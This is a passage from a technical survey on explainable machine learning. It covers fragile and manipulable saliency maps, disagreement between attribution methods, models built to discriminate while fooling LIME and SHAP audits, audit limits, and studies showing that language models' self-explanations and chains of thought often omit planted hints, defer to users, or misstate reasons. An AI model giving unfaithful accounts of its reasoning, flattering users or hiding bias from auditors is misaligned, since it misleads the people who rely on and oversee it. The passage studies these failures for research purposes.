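A proof's usefulness depends on its region, the range of input changes it covers. For one handwritten 0, VeriX proved that no change of up to 1% per pixel could alter the label, so every pixel counted as irrelevant and the explanation was empty. Larger limits give more informative explanations, but these explanations tend to include more pixels and take longer to compute. Wu, Wu and Barrett compare VeriX's guaranteed stability with the anchors' failures, but the guarantee for digits covers changes of up to 5% per pixel, while the anchors were tested on entirely new backgrounds. Adding or removing the watermark on the horse photographs would probably fall outside such a region too, because it can change pixels by much more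 than 5%.

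## Unstable, conflicting and manipulated explanations

Even if a proof shows that no small change to an image can flip its label, a small change may still completely alter the heat map explaining that label. Two methods may also give conflicting explanations of the same output, and a dishonest supplier can build a model whose explanations mislead people.

### Heat maps that change when the label doesn't

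Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, call an explanation fragile if a nearly identical image can get the same label but a very different explanation. They tested the plain gradient, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT (a method related to LRP) on 512 photographs that a network had classified correctly. They changed each pixel's brightness by at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255.

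Even after random changes of this size, fewer than 30% of the 1,000 highest-ranked pixels stayed in the top 1,000 on average, but the changes mostly reordered pixels locally and left the overall shape of the map intact. Changes designed to disturb the map altered it much more. In one case, the network still classified the image as a trailer truck, but the highlighted area moved to a cloud above the truck.

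In *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019) altered images so that their explanation maps resembled a target chosen in advance. For example, they made the map for a dog resemble the map for a cat, using changes that people could hardly see. They tried this on 100 images for each of six methods, including Integrated Gradients, Guided Backpropagation and LRP. The label never changed, and the median change in the network's outputs was around 0.001.

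### Why the map can change so much

Contour lines on a hiking map illustrate the explanation that Dombrowski and colleagues give. The steepest way uphill is always at right angles to the contour line. Walkers who follow a contour stay at the same height, but the uphill direction changes quickly where the line bends sharply. For a classifier, the position is the image, the height is the label's score and the uphill direction is the gradient, which the simplest heat map shows.

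All the images with the same score form a surface. Dombrowski and colleagues prove that for two nearby images p and q on that surface,

‖h(p) − h(q)‖ ≤ |λ| × d(p, q) ≤ β × C × d(p, q)

- h is the gradient, scaled to a length of 1.
- λ is the sharpest curvature of the surface in that area.
- d(p, q) is the shortest distance between the images along the surface. If the surface winds a lot, this can be much longer than the direct distance, so images that look almost the same can have very different maps.
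- C depends on the network's weights, and β measures how abruptly the network's units switch on.

Units that turn negative numbers into zero switch on instantly, which gives the surface sharp corners. The theorem covers networks whose units switch on gradually, and its bound gets looser as β rises and the units switch on more abruptly.

A model whose score is the smaller of two inputs has such a corner. When the inputs are 1.00 and 1.01, the score is 1.00 and the gradient gives all the weight to the first input. When they are 1.01 and 1.00, the score is still 1.00, but the gradient gives all the weight to the second.

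The problem is worse for images because they have so many pixels. Ghorbani and colleagues show that tiny changes to many pixels can add up to a large change in the gradient. As expected, in their experiments, maps were less fragile for small images than for large ones.

### Whether the method or the model is at fault

In the two-input example, both gradients are correct. Ghorbani and colleagues likewise say that each of their maps correctly measures the network's sensitivity at its own image, and that the network itself is fragile.

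Sometimes the explanation method itself causes the instability. Bove, Laugel and colleagues (2024), in *Why do explanations fail?*, note that many methods rely on random samples, so they can give different explanations for the same input. Running such a method twice on one input reveals this instability, because the model hasn't changed between runs.

A correct saliency map may still be of little use if the model's gradient changes sharply between similar images. A doctor probably wants to know which part of an X-ray mattered, and would expect the answer to hold for a nearly identical X-ray. The gradient measures only how the output responds to tiny changes in one particular image. But a stable map is not necessarily a good one, since Guided Backpropagation's maps stayed stable even when researchers randomised the network's weights.

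### Averaging the map or smoothing the model

SmoothGrad makes maps more stable by averaging them over noisy copies of the input. For the model that returns the smaller of two inputs, adding random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 gives average weights of 0.53 and 0.47. Swapping the inputs swaps these weights, so each changes by only 0.06. However, the averaged weights no longer describe the effect of tiny changes at the original point, where raising the larger input has no effect.

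Dombrowski and colleagues also replaced the network's abrupt units with gradual ones, but only while computing the map, so the classifier stayed the same. Both this method and SmoothGrad recovered the original maps from manipulated images. They also made the maps substantially harder to manipulate when the attacker knew about the smoothing. Gradual units need only one pass through the network and back, whereas SmoothGrad typically needs 10 to 50.

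In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026) smoothed the model instead, using adversarial training, in which a network is trained on images altered to make it fail. In a third version of each network, they also added a layer that blurs its internal grids. The table shows results for small pictures of clothes (FMNIST), small colour photographs (CIFAR-10) and larger photographs (ImageNette), with plain gradients as the heat maps.

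| Measure | Data | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | Adversarial training and blur |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Clothes | 89.9% | 79.9% | 80.3% |
| Accuracy | Small photographs | 90.9% | 80.5% | 80.8% |
| Accuracy | Larger photographs | 96.3% | 70.8% | 66.6% |
| Instability relative to output (lower is better) | Clothes | 11.03 | 13.12 | 11.77 |
| Instability relative to output (lower is better) | Small photographs | 2.33 | 2.55 | 2.54 |
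| Instability relative to output (lower is better) | Larger photographs | 2.74 | 2.88 | 2.77 |
| Faithfulness in a deletion test (higher is better) | Clothes | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.23 |
| Faithfulness in a deletion test (higher is better) | Small photographs | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.24 |
| Faithfulness in a deletion test (higher is better) | Larger photographs | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.19 |

When the researchers added random noise to the images, adversarial training kept the maps more similar, and the blur helped further. But the ordinary networks did best on all three datasets on the instability measure in the table, which divides the change in the map by the change in the model's scores. This measure may be partly unfair to adversarial training, which teaches a network to change its scores less, so the same change in the map produces a higher instability value.

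The deletion test replaced removed pixels with estimates based on the surrounding pixels. Plain gradients did better with the blurred networks, sometimes slightly and sometimes clearly. Integrated Gradients improved on both sets of photographs but got worse on clothes, where its score fell from 0.32 to 0.28.

Bhusal and colleagues also asked 65 graduate students with experience in computer vision to rate 60 plain-gradient maps on a five-point scale.

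| Statement | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | Adversarial training and blur |
|---|---|---|---|
| The map gives enough information to understand the decision | 2.08 | 2.99 | 3.33 |
| The map makes me trust the classification | 2.02 | 3.08 | 3.14 |

When the students compared all three maps side by side, 58% found the one from the blurred network easiest to understand. But ratings of sufficiency and trust don't measure faithfulness. The students didn't have to predict an output or judge what would change it, and some praised the maps for matching the object in the picture, which only makes a map plausible. The networks behind the maps they trusted most make about twice as many mistakes on ordinary images of these kinds as the networks behind the maps they trusted least.

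### When methods disagree

A stable explanation can still conflict with one from another method. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*. Of these, 22 almost always used several explanation methods on the same output, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. The researchers based six measures of disagreement on the interviewees' descriptions.

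The lender gives a score of 0.5 to the applicant with only a steady income. The gradient is 0.3 for income, 0.1 for postcode and 0.4 for low debt. The SHAP values, measured against the average applicant, are 0.20, −0.05 and −0.15 respectively. The table compares these two explanations, using the top two features for the first four measures and all three for the others. The rankings ignore sign.

| Measure | What it calculates | Result |
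|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | Share of the top k features that appear in both lists | 1 |
| Rank agreement | Share that appear in both lists at the same rank | 0 |
| Sign agreement | Share that appear in both lists with the same sign | 0.5 |
| Signed rank agreement | Share that appear in both lists with the same rank and sign | 0 |
| Rank correlation | Spearman's correlation between the two rankings | 0.5 |
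| Pairwise rank agreement | Share of pairs of features that both methods put in the same order | 0.67 |

The gradient and the SHAP value for debt have opposite signs, but both mean that debt is lowering the applicant's score. The gradient is positive because low debt would raise the score, and the SHAP value is negative because this applicant's high debt lowered it.

The measures can also miss real differences because they ignore the size of the numbers. For the applicant with all three features, the gradient gives low debt 0.4 and SHAP gives it 0.2, but all six measures show perfect agreement. Krishna and colleagues left size out because 24 of the 25 interviewees said that numbers from different methods aren't comparable. But someone predicting the effect of a change still needs to know which number to use.

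The researchers then compared LIME, Kernel SHAP and four gradient methods. They used enough samples for the explanations to stabilize, so random variation probably explains little of the disagreement.

- Rearrest data: for a neural network with seven features, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had negative rank correlations on multiple cases. The plain gradient consistently agreed with SmoothGrad but disagreed with Integrated Gradients.
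- News articles: for most pairs of methods, fewer than 10% of the top 11 words had the same rank in both explanations.
- Photographs: LIME and Kernel SHAP had a rank correlation of 0.90 when they scored whole regions of the image. Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which score single pixels, had a correlation of 0.001.

Some of these figures depend on how many features there are. If two methods each pick the top five of seven features, they must share at least three, so feature agreement can't fall below 0.6, and it would average 0.71 if the rankings were random.

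### How practitioners choose between explanations

In a separate study, Krishna and colleagues showed 25 researchers and industry practitioners pairs of explanations for the rearrest model. When participants saw a disagreement, they chose Kernel SHAP in 66.7% of the pairs that included it, and Gradient × Input in only 7.0%.

About a third of the reasons people gave for choosing one explanation over another concerned the method's theory or publication date, and another third concerned which explanation better matched their intuition. A further 23% were that LIME and SHAP are better for tabular data. Choosing by intuition favours plausible explanations and could lead people to reject one that reveals an unexpected fault.

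Fourteen participants had encountered such disagreements in their own work. Seven of them used personal rules of thumb, five had no clear way to decide, and two suggested measuring how well each explanation matched the model.

*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that different explanation methods agree about them, and uses the same six measures. Agreement would make the choice easier, but two methods can agree and both be misleading. Disagreement can also be informative when the methods answer different questions, as they did for the applicant's debt. But when methods disagree, as Bove and colleagues point out, a dishonest provider can pick whichever explanation makes an unfair decision look reasonable.

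### Biased models that look harmless

A dishonest supplier can also change the model itself to exploit the unrealistic inputs that LIME and Kernel SHAP use. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) showed in *Fooling LIME and SHAP* that a model can discriminate against real people and still look harmless in the explanations these methods produce.

The original models based every decision on race or gender, using data on rearrest, local crime rates and loans. After the manipulation, an irrelevant feature ranked first in 91% to 100% of LIME's explanations and 84% to 100% of SHAP's, depending on the data. In another version of the test, the manipulation removed race from first place in only about 70% of SHAP's explanations.

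The deception had limits. Models built to fool LIME did not fool SHAP, so an auditor who used both might have noticed a conflict. Models built to fool SHAP matched the original biased decisions in only 75% to 91% of cases. The decisions about real people also stayed heavily biased, so an auditor could have found the bias without any explanations, by comparing decisions across groups.

One defence is to query the model with more realistic inputs. Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja (2021), in *Better sampling in explanation methods can prevent dieselgate-like deception*, generated such inputs with three programs that had learned the patterns in the training data. Two of them made LIME considerably harder to fool on the rearrest and loan data, even when the attacker used the same programs. They didn't help much on the crime data, which has 100 closely related features, such as population shares that must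 add up to one. The third program made LIME easier to fool.

Realistic sampling can also change the explanations of models that were not built to deceive. Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja found considerable changes for LIME but very small ones for SHAP. A user who switches to the safer version of LIME may therefore get a different explanation of the same decision.

### Checking explanations afterwards

Customers who don't trust a company could pool their decisions and explanations and look for contradictions. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024), in *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, worked out how many cases they would need. They treat each explanation as a simple rule g together with a region R in which the rule is supposed to match the model f. The rule's error is

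L = Pr[g(x′) ≠ f(x′) | x′ is in R]

where x′ is a randomly chosen customer. The auditor sets a limit γ on this error and tries to estimate the share of explanations that reach or exceed it.

The difficulty is that testing a rule takes other customers who fall inside its region. Let λ be the share of customers in the smallest region, and let ε be the larger of the two error margins that the auditor allows. The researchers prove that for any auditing method, there is a model and a set of explanations that will make it fail at least a third of the time if the number of cases is no more than

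c₀ / (ε × λ^(1 − c₁ε))

where c₀ and c₁ are constants. For small ε, this number grows almost in proportion to 1/λ. If a region contains one customer in a million, a million random cases will include only about one from that region. The researchers also describe an auditing method that succeeds with a number of cases roughly proportional to 1/λ, so audits are practical when the regions are large.

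Regions can be extremely small when a model has many features. The researchers give an example in which the data lie on three nested spheres and the model labels the middle one differently from the other two. For a point on the outer sphere, any linear rule on a ball-shaped region is either wrong for at least a sixth of the cases there or covers at most 3^(1 − d) of the data, where d is the number of features. With 20 features, that share is less than one case in a billion.

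The impossibility result applies only when the auditor gets random cases, can't choose inputs and can't look inside the model. At least one feature must also vary continuously, so the result doesn't cover the lender's three yes/no questions. It describes the worst case, and a particular audit may need far fewer cases. Shapley values don't fit the framework because they come with no clear region or rule. LIME and gradient methods fit only if someone decides which region their explanations are meant to cover.

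Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg conclude that auditors need more access to the model. An auditor who can choose inputs could test many points inside one region, although a dishonest supplier might recognise unrealistic ones. *XAudit* (2022) studies auditors who choose queries and learn about the model from its explanations. It finds that counterfactual explanations can greatly reduce the number of queries needed to test whether a linear model is sensitive to a feature, but this helps only if the supplier's explanations are true.

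A company can pass an audit without being open about its model. The lender's rule about steady income and low debt would pass because it is correct for everyone it covers, even though it leaves out the postcode.

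## Explanations that language models give of their own answers

If a language model rejects someone's loan application, that person can ask it why and get reasons in plain words, without needing gradients, weights or altered inputs. To test whether such self-explanations are faithful, researchers usually change the input and check whether the model then behaves as its explanation implies.

### Why a stated reason can be unfaithful

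A language model writes an explanation as it writes any other text, by repeatedly choosing a likely next word. It has learned from human writing what a sensible reason for refusing a loan looks like, so it can give that reason whether or not the reason affected the decision. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) adds that models may give misleading reasons because they tend to agree with users or make things up.

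*Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin et al., 2023) drew wide attention to this problem. According to *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (Hase and Potts, 2026), Turpin and colleagues showed that models interpret the evidence in a prompt selectively, to reach conclusions that seem settled in advance. Many tests of faithfulness now plant a hint in a question, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours answer B. If removing the hint changes the model's answer, a faithful explanation of the original answer would mention the hint.

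Newer models still often leave the hint out of their explanations. The August 2026 study *Would this change your answer?* asked models to explain answers that a hint had changed. On exam questions, the small model Qwen3-8B attributed its answer to the hint 9% of the time, and the much larger Qwen3.5-397B did so 38% of the time. When the hint was the user's opinion about who was to blame in a personal dispute, the figures were 1% and 0%.

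Models also misstate their reasons when nobody has planted a hint. In the same study, a user asked Qwen3-8B to pick two shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. In its chain of thought, the model reasoned that *Phineas and Ferb* was a good choice because it had been a big hit. The model picked the show in all 30 responses when it was listed first, but in only 4 of 30 when it was listed last.

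People have a similar problem. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* cites the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson, who argued in 1977 that people often can't directly observe the processes behind their judgments and rely instead on general beliefs about how decisions are made. In later experiments, researchers secretly switched what people had chosen and asked them to explain the choice. Explanations of the switched choices read much like explanations of real ones, so a coherent explanation can be inaccurate.

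### Predicting the answer to a related question

*Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) proposes judging a self-explanation by how well it lets a person infer the model's answers to related questions, which the paper calls counterfactual simulatability. If a model says that eagles can fly because all birds can, a reader would expect it to say that penguins can fly too.

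This applies the simulation task to text, because the reader predicts the model's output for a new input. With yes/no questions, it is also a form of the counterfactual task. The reader has already seen the first answer, so predicting the second means judging whether the change in the question changes the answer.

In the study, language models wrote the related questions. People then decided what answer the explanation implied for each one, if any, and the researchers compared this with what the original model answered. They calculated two scores:

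precision = (1 / |C|) × Σ 1[h(x′) = o(x′)]

generality = 1 − average of α(x′, x″)

- C is the set of related questions for which the explanation implies an answer, and |C| is their number.
- h(x′) is the answer that a person infers for the question x′, and o(x′) is the model's actual answer. The term in square brackets counts 1 if they match and 0 if they don't.
- α(x′, x″) is the similarity of two different questions in C, measured for example by how many words they share.

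Suppose the lender sends its false rule, "the lender approves everyone with a steady income", to the applicant with a steady income, a listed postcode and high debt. The rule implies an answer for the three other kinds of applicant with a steady income and is right about two of them, so its precision is 67%. People without a steady income don't count towards precision, because the rule, read strictly, implies nothing about them. A rule that covered more varied applicants would be more general, but not necessarily more precise.

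Chen and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on yes/no questions that take several steps of reasoning. Precision ranged from 77% to 84%. In one case, GPT-4 said it would be hard to find a bacon sandwich in Casablanca, because Morocco is a Muslim-majority country where people don't often eat pork. But it then said that pork belly would not be hard to find there.

The precision of the explanations had almost no correlation with how plausible people found them (about 0.02), although different people's plausibility ratings correlated with each other at about 0.38. Training a model to write explanations that people like may therefore not make them more precise.

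A precision of 80% is also less impressive than it sounds, because guessing gets half of all yes/no questions right and the study had no baseline without explanations. Some related questions are also poor tests of an explanation, because answering them requires information it doesn't give. For example, a model's explanation for answering that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea might compare their weights. To predict the model's answer to whether a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill, a reader would also need to know what weight the model would give for the bill.

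### How much explanations add

In *ALMANACS*, Mills, Su and colleagues (2023) included a baseline. They gave two small language models yes/no questions with no objectively right answer, on topics such as hiring and moral dilemmas, so that a predictor couldn't succeed just by knowing the subject. GPT-4 read ten similar questions with the model's answers, then estimated the probability that the model would say yes to a new question.

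Without explanations, GPT-4's average error was 0.10 for one model and 0.08 for the other, where 0 is a perfect prediction. When it also read the models' own explanations of the ten answers, its average error was 0.10 for both. Counterfactuals, attention weights and Integrated Gradients did not consistently reduce the error either. The two models had only 3 and 7 billion weights, so the result is weak evidence about today's systems.

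Mayne and colleagues ran a similar comparison on 18 newer models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. The models read short descriptions of people and other cases from seven datasets and answered yes/no questions about them, such as whether a patient had heart disease or whether an employee was likely to quit. Each model also explained its answer, either before or after giving it.

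The researchers paired each question with another real case that differed in at most two details, such as the patient's age and type of chest pain. This gave 7,000 pairs, 1,000 from each dataset. Five other language models then predicted the answer to the second question, once with the explanation of the first answer and once without it. The score was the normalised simulatability gain:

NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

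For example, if explanations raise accuracy from 80% to 86%, they remove 6 of the 20 percentage points of error, so the NSG is 30%. A score of 100% means that every prediction made with explanations is correct, and a negative score means that explanations lower accuracy.

Explanations from all 18 models raised accuracy, by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, or 11% to 37% of the possible improvement. Within the Qwen 3 family, larger models gave more helpful explanations, but the researchers found no clear trend among the proprietary models. The gain varied by subject, from 6% on moral dilemmas about self-driving cars to 43% on diabetes.

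Perfect prediction was impossible because a language model can give different answers to the same question. Mayne and colleagues estimated the best achievable score by asking two models the same questions repeatedly. For Qwen3-32B, a predictor that always knew the model's most likely answer would have reached an NSG of 78%, compared with the 36% achieved using the model's explanations. For Gemma 3 27B, the figures were 91% and 35%. Randomness in the models' answers therefore explains only part of the shortfall from a perfect score.

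### Explanations that misled every predictor

Explanations can help on average even if some of them do harm. Mayne and colleagues called an explanation highly misleading if it led all five predictors to the wrong answer. This happened in about 15% of cases for the smallest model and in 6% to 9% for the leading models.

In one of the moral dilemmas, a car could continue straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, explaining that the numbers were equal and that it was following a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve. Claude Opus 4.5 did much the same.

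In the income data, changing a person's education or occupation made misleading explanations more common, but changing their sex, race or age did not. The researchers think that models mainly have trouble putting into words how they use the features most relevant to the task, rather than hiding their use of sensitive ones.

### Unexpected behaviour in ordinary prompts

*Would this change your answer?* studied a different kind of behaviour and reached a more negative conclusion. Its system, CHIVE, ran a model 30 times on each of thousands of prompts, most of them from real chatbot conversations. Another language model picked out surprising behaviour and edited the prompt in several ways to find the cause.

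In one case, a user asked Gemma 3 27B to explain an animation script that contained this function:

randomNum(max, min) = floor(random × max) + min

Here "random" is a number from 0 up to but not including 1, and "floor" rounds down. For randomNum(10, 2), the first part gives a whole number from 0 to 9, and adding 2 gives a result from 2 to 11. Gemma usually worked through these steps correctly but then said the result would be between 2 and 9. The table shows how often it made this mistake after various edits.

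| Prompt | Responses with the mistake |
|---|---|
| Original, with the names "max" and "min" | 87% |
| Names changed to "upper" and "lower" | 57% |
| Names changed to "range" and "offset" | 20% |
| Names changed to "a" and "b" | 3% |
| Original names, with a comment explaining what each number does | 73% |
| Original names, without the rest of the script | 93% |

The calculation is the same every time, so the names must have caused the model's mistakes. The effect depends on both names, since changing only "max" to "a" cut the mistakes to about 17%. A self-explanation such as "I was careless with the arithmetic" would sound reasonable but would not help anyone predict these results.

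To test explanations, the researchers used edits that had changed a behaviour's frequency by at least 50 percentage points and edits that had changed it by at most 15. A predictor read the conversation and a description of the edit, then estimated the probability that the edit mattered. The explanations that Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-397B gave of their own behaviour did not improve the predictions of any of the five language models used as predictors.

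Three tools for reading a model's activations (the numbers it computes between input and output) did not help either. An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. A natural-language autoencoder describes the activations in words, and a sparse autoencoder breaks them down into labelled features. The table shows, for Gemma 3 27B, how often a predictor gave a higher probability to an edit that mattered than to one that didn't. Guessing would score 50%.

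| Information | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 81.4% | 81.9% | 79.3% |
| With activation oracle | 81.0% | 81.0% | 78.4% |
| With natural-language autoencoder | 80.8% | 81.2% | 65.4% |
| With sparse autoencoder | 81.2% | 80.9% | 74.6% |

The tools often identified both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but almost never the link between them. The natural-language autoencoder's output explicitly included the cause for only 3 of 479 edits that mattered.

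The autoencoder's descriptions could also mislead the predictor. In one conversation, a user asked what goals streamers set on Twitch, a video site, and Gemma looked up a channel called "xqc", a name it had copied from the default setting of an unrelated tool. The descriptions were about listing famous streamers, and xQc is one, so the predictor wrongly concluded that changing the default would make no difference.

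### Why the two studies disagree

The two studies had models explain very different things. Mayne and colleagues' prompts listed a few relevant facts, and an explanation could help just by indicating which ones mattered to the model's answer. CHIVE's prompts were often long and messy, and the cause of an answer could be anything from a parameter's name to the order of a list.

CHIVE also selected behaviour for being unexpected, and much of that behaviour was mistaken. An explanation based on how people normally reason will often fit a routine decision but is likely to miss the cause of a strange one. The choice of models probably matters less, because both studies included Qwen 3 models.

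Mayne and colleagues' results support using self-explanations as partial evidence of how a model weighs the facts in routine decisions, such as loan applications with a few standard questions. They don't justify relying on any single explanation, because many were highly misleading. The CHIVE results are a reason not to treat a model's explanation of its own odd behaviour as a diagnosis. Editing the prompt and rerunning the model is a better way to investigate such behaviour, and a full CHIVE investigation cost only one or two dollars.

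CHIVE's result for the activation tools applies only to natural behaviour with causes that prompt edits can reveal. Similar tools have helped researchers find secrets and hidden goals that others had deliberately trained into a model. That training tends to leave traces that are easier to spot because they are unrelated to the current prompt.

### Whether models know themselves better than others do

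A self-explanation can be useful even if the model didn't produce it by introspection, because any sensible account of why a patient might have heart disease could help someone predict the model's next answer. Mayne and colleagues tested this by replacing each explanation with one from a model in another family that had given the same answer. The table shows the resulting NSG for the top three models in each family.

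| Family | Model's own explanation | Another model's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

Models' own explanations were better than other models' explanations in every family, by 1.7 to 4.3 points. Mayne and colleagues take this as evidence that models have access to information about themselves that outsiders can't get from their answers. But other models' explanations achieved 88% to 95% of the same gain, so most of the benefit came from reasons an outsider could have written. The rest might not require a model to observe its own reasoning either. For example, a model that generally puts a lot of weight on age will tend to mention age in its explanations.

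Other tests of privileged access have given conflicting results. The CHIVE researchers trained Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B to predict how edits would change their own behaviour, and also trained each to predict the other from the same data. Neither model predicted itself better than the other model predicted it. *Introspective Coupling* (2026) found a different kind of self-knowledge. Training a model to predict its own behaviour also changed that behaviour somewhat, and the model's predictions fitted its new behaviour better than the old behaviour it had been trained to describe.

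*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which a researcher inserted an activation pattern for writing in capital letters into a model during an unrelated query. When asked whether it noticed anything unusual, the model could sometimes name the idea. However, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) cites a finding about temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's answers are. Models were no better at guessing their own temperature than another model's. It concludes that models can have privileged access to their own internal states for certain tasks, but not reliably.

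### People as predictors and other forms of explanation

Mayne et al. and the CHIVE team used language models as predictors, but explanations may help people less. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, explanations raised a weaker language model's accuracy by about 31 percentage points on average and a stronger one's by about 15. But when 28 people predicted GPT-4's answers, explanations raised their accuracy only from 61.4% to 63.4%. That is a difference of 14 answers out of 700, which may be due to chance.

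Meanwhile, people's confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5. Explanations helped when they stated a criterion that also applied to the second question. They sometimes made predictions worse when they contained a convincing detail that was irrelevant to the model's next answer. One participant read an explanation that compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs and wrongly predicted that the model would call police work dangerous.

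*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026) compares self-explanations with feature attributions turned into sentences. Three small models answered questions about Wikipedia passages, and GPT-5 mini predicted their answers to other questions about the same passages. The attributions came from a method that alters parts of the passage and records how the answer changes. The table shows how much each type of explanation increased the share of answers that GPT-5 mini predicted exactly.

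| Explanation | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Chain of thought | +18.4 to +24.0 |
| Most important sentence, quoted in a fixed template | +9.9 to +16.9 |
| Explanation given after the answer | +2.8 to +4.5 |
| Important text, put into fluent words by a language model | +1.7 to +2.4 |
| Most important word, in a fixed template | −1.1 to +0.6 |

Quoting the right sentence was much more useful than giving a fluent paraphrase, and more useful than the model's own post-hoc explanation. A self-explanation is therefore not always the best choice when an attribution is available.

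The chain of thought probably raises accuracy so much partly because it contains information about the passage. One chain of thought included the fact that the passage never mentioned an Office of Eastern Medicine, and the predictor then had to predict the model's answer to a question about when that office was founded. Llama 3's chains of thought also raised accuracy by an average of 18.2 points when used to predict the other two models' answers, compared with 24.0 points for Llama 3's own. Neither Chen and colleagues nor Hong and Roth, in their earlier study, found a clear advantage for the chain of thought over explanations given after the answer.

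### Training models to give faithful reasons

Hase and Potts tried to make a language model's chain of thought more faithful through training. A second language model used the reasoning to predict how the first would answer a changed question. The training rewarded reasoning that led to correct predictions and discouraged reasoning that didn't. When a chain of thought led to a wrong prediction, the model rewrote it, for example by adding that a hint had influenced the answer.

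With planted hints, the training raised by about 35 points a score that combines how often the second model detects that a hint mattered with how often it avoids false alarms. On one set of logic problems, the second model detected 12% of influential hints before the training and 87% afterwards, with false alarms below 3%. On general related questions, accuracy rose by only about 2 points. In two of the four datasets, that gain came from the model's answers becoming more predictable rather than from better reasoning.

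In one example, a user asked whether it was wrong to eat a spouse's last donut and said they thought it wasn't. Before training, the model's reasoning mentioned this opinion but justified agreeing with it by calling the act minor. After training, the model still deferred to the user, but it wrote that people would typically consider the act unacceptable and that it would adjust its answer to match the user's view.

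Hase and Potts also saw no transfer between training on hints and training on general questions. Training raised the score from 34% to 72% for hints in favour of an answer, but only from 53% to 57% for hints against one, such as a note marking an option as incorrect.

The CHIVE researchers used their investigations, which covered a much wider range of behaviour, as training data. After being trained to answer yes or no to "would this edit change your behaviour?", the models predicted the effects of edits about as accurately as Claude Opus 4.8, including on a type of prompt they hadn't trained on.

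When models were trained to write full explanations, their explanations helped weak predictors but misled strong ones, because the specific causes they gave were stated confidently but often wrong.

### Naming the smallest change that would flip the answer

A language model can also write its own counterfactual explanation, without the searches that other kinds of model require. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) treats such an explanation as faithful if the change it proposes flips the model's answer, and separately measures how small that change is.

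In an earlier study led by Mayne, *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025), models were asked for a change to the input that would flip their answer. They usually gave one that worked but was much larger than necessary. When asked for the smallest such change, they usually gave one too small to flip the answer.

Both errors would mislead an applicant with high debt, an unlisted postcode and no steady income, whom the lender declines at 0.2. The smallest change needed for approval is a steady income together with either low debt or a listed postcode. If the lender were a language model that advised changing all three answers, the advice would work but include one unnecessary change. If it said that a steady income was enough, the applicant could find steady work, reapply and still be declined at 0.5. Anyone who could query the model again could catch the second error by submitting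 the form with only the income changed. To catch the first, they would have to test smaller changes as well as the one the model advised.

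## What an explanation allows one to infer: the impossibility proofs

An applicant who can't resubmit the form has to work out from the explanation alone what a change would do. Even when the software computes every feature attribution exactly, the applicant can't safely infer from a positive number that increasing the feature would help, or from a zero that the feature doesn't matter. Two groups of researchers have proved how extensive this problem is.

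### A zero that doesn't mean "no effect"

Suppose an applicant has low debt, no steady income and an unlisted postcode. The lender gives this applicant a score of 0.2, the same as someone without low debt, a steady income or a listed postcode. With that second person as the reference, all three Shapley values are zero, even though a steady income would raise the applicant's score to 0.9.

Income gets a zero because neither the applicant nor the reference has a steady income, so the calculation never switches that answer. Using the average of all eight kinds of applicant as the reference removes this error but introduces another. Income then gets −0.30, but low debt gets 0.05 even though taking on debt would leave this applicant's score at 0.2.

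*Regional Explanations* (Amoukou and Brunel, 2026) shows that Shapley values can credit locally irrelevant features in this way even when the features are independent and the calculation is exact. It also points out that a feature's contributions can cancel out. For example, suppose a model gives a score of 1 if two yes/no answers agree and 0 if they don't. The applicant answers yes to both questions and the reference answers no to both. Changing the reference's answers to the applicant's one at a time lowers the score by 1 and then raises it by 1, whichever answer changes first. Shapley values average over both orders, so both are zero, although changing either of the applicant's answers alone would cut the score from 1 to 0.

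Researchers have made this inference in published work. Bilodeau and colleagues quote a study of eligibility rules for cancer trials in which Liu and colleagues took Shapley values near zero to mean that a rule had no effect on a standard measure of patient survival.

These small examples show that the inference is invalid, but they are not instances of Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem, which concerns continuous features and a large class of possible models. The lender has only three yes/no questions and one formula.

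### Completeness and linearity

The theorem covers every attribution method with two properties:

- Completeness: the attributions add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output for the reference cases.
- Linearity: if the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, then each feature gets the attribution it would get if its function were the whole model.

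SHAP has both properties, and so does Integrated Gradients under mild conditions on the model. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME do not. For a model that is a sum of single-feature functions, the two properties leave only one possible attribution for feature j:

fⱼ(xⱼ) − average of fⱼ over the reference cases

All complete and linear methods must agree on such models, so a single proof can cover them all.

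### Guessing which way the output moves

Bilodeau and colleagues treat the user's question as a hypothesis test. The user wants to know how the output changes as one feature moves within a set distance of its current value while the others stay fixed. To answer this, the user must at least be able to distinguish two possible behaviours, such as "the score rises with income" and "the score falls with income". The user sees the attributions and can apply any rule to them, including a randomised one, to choose between the two.

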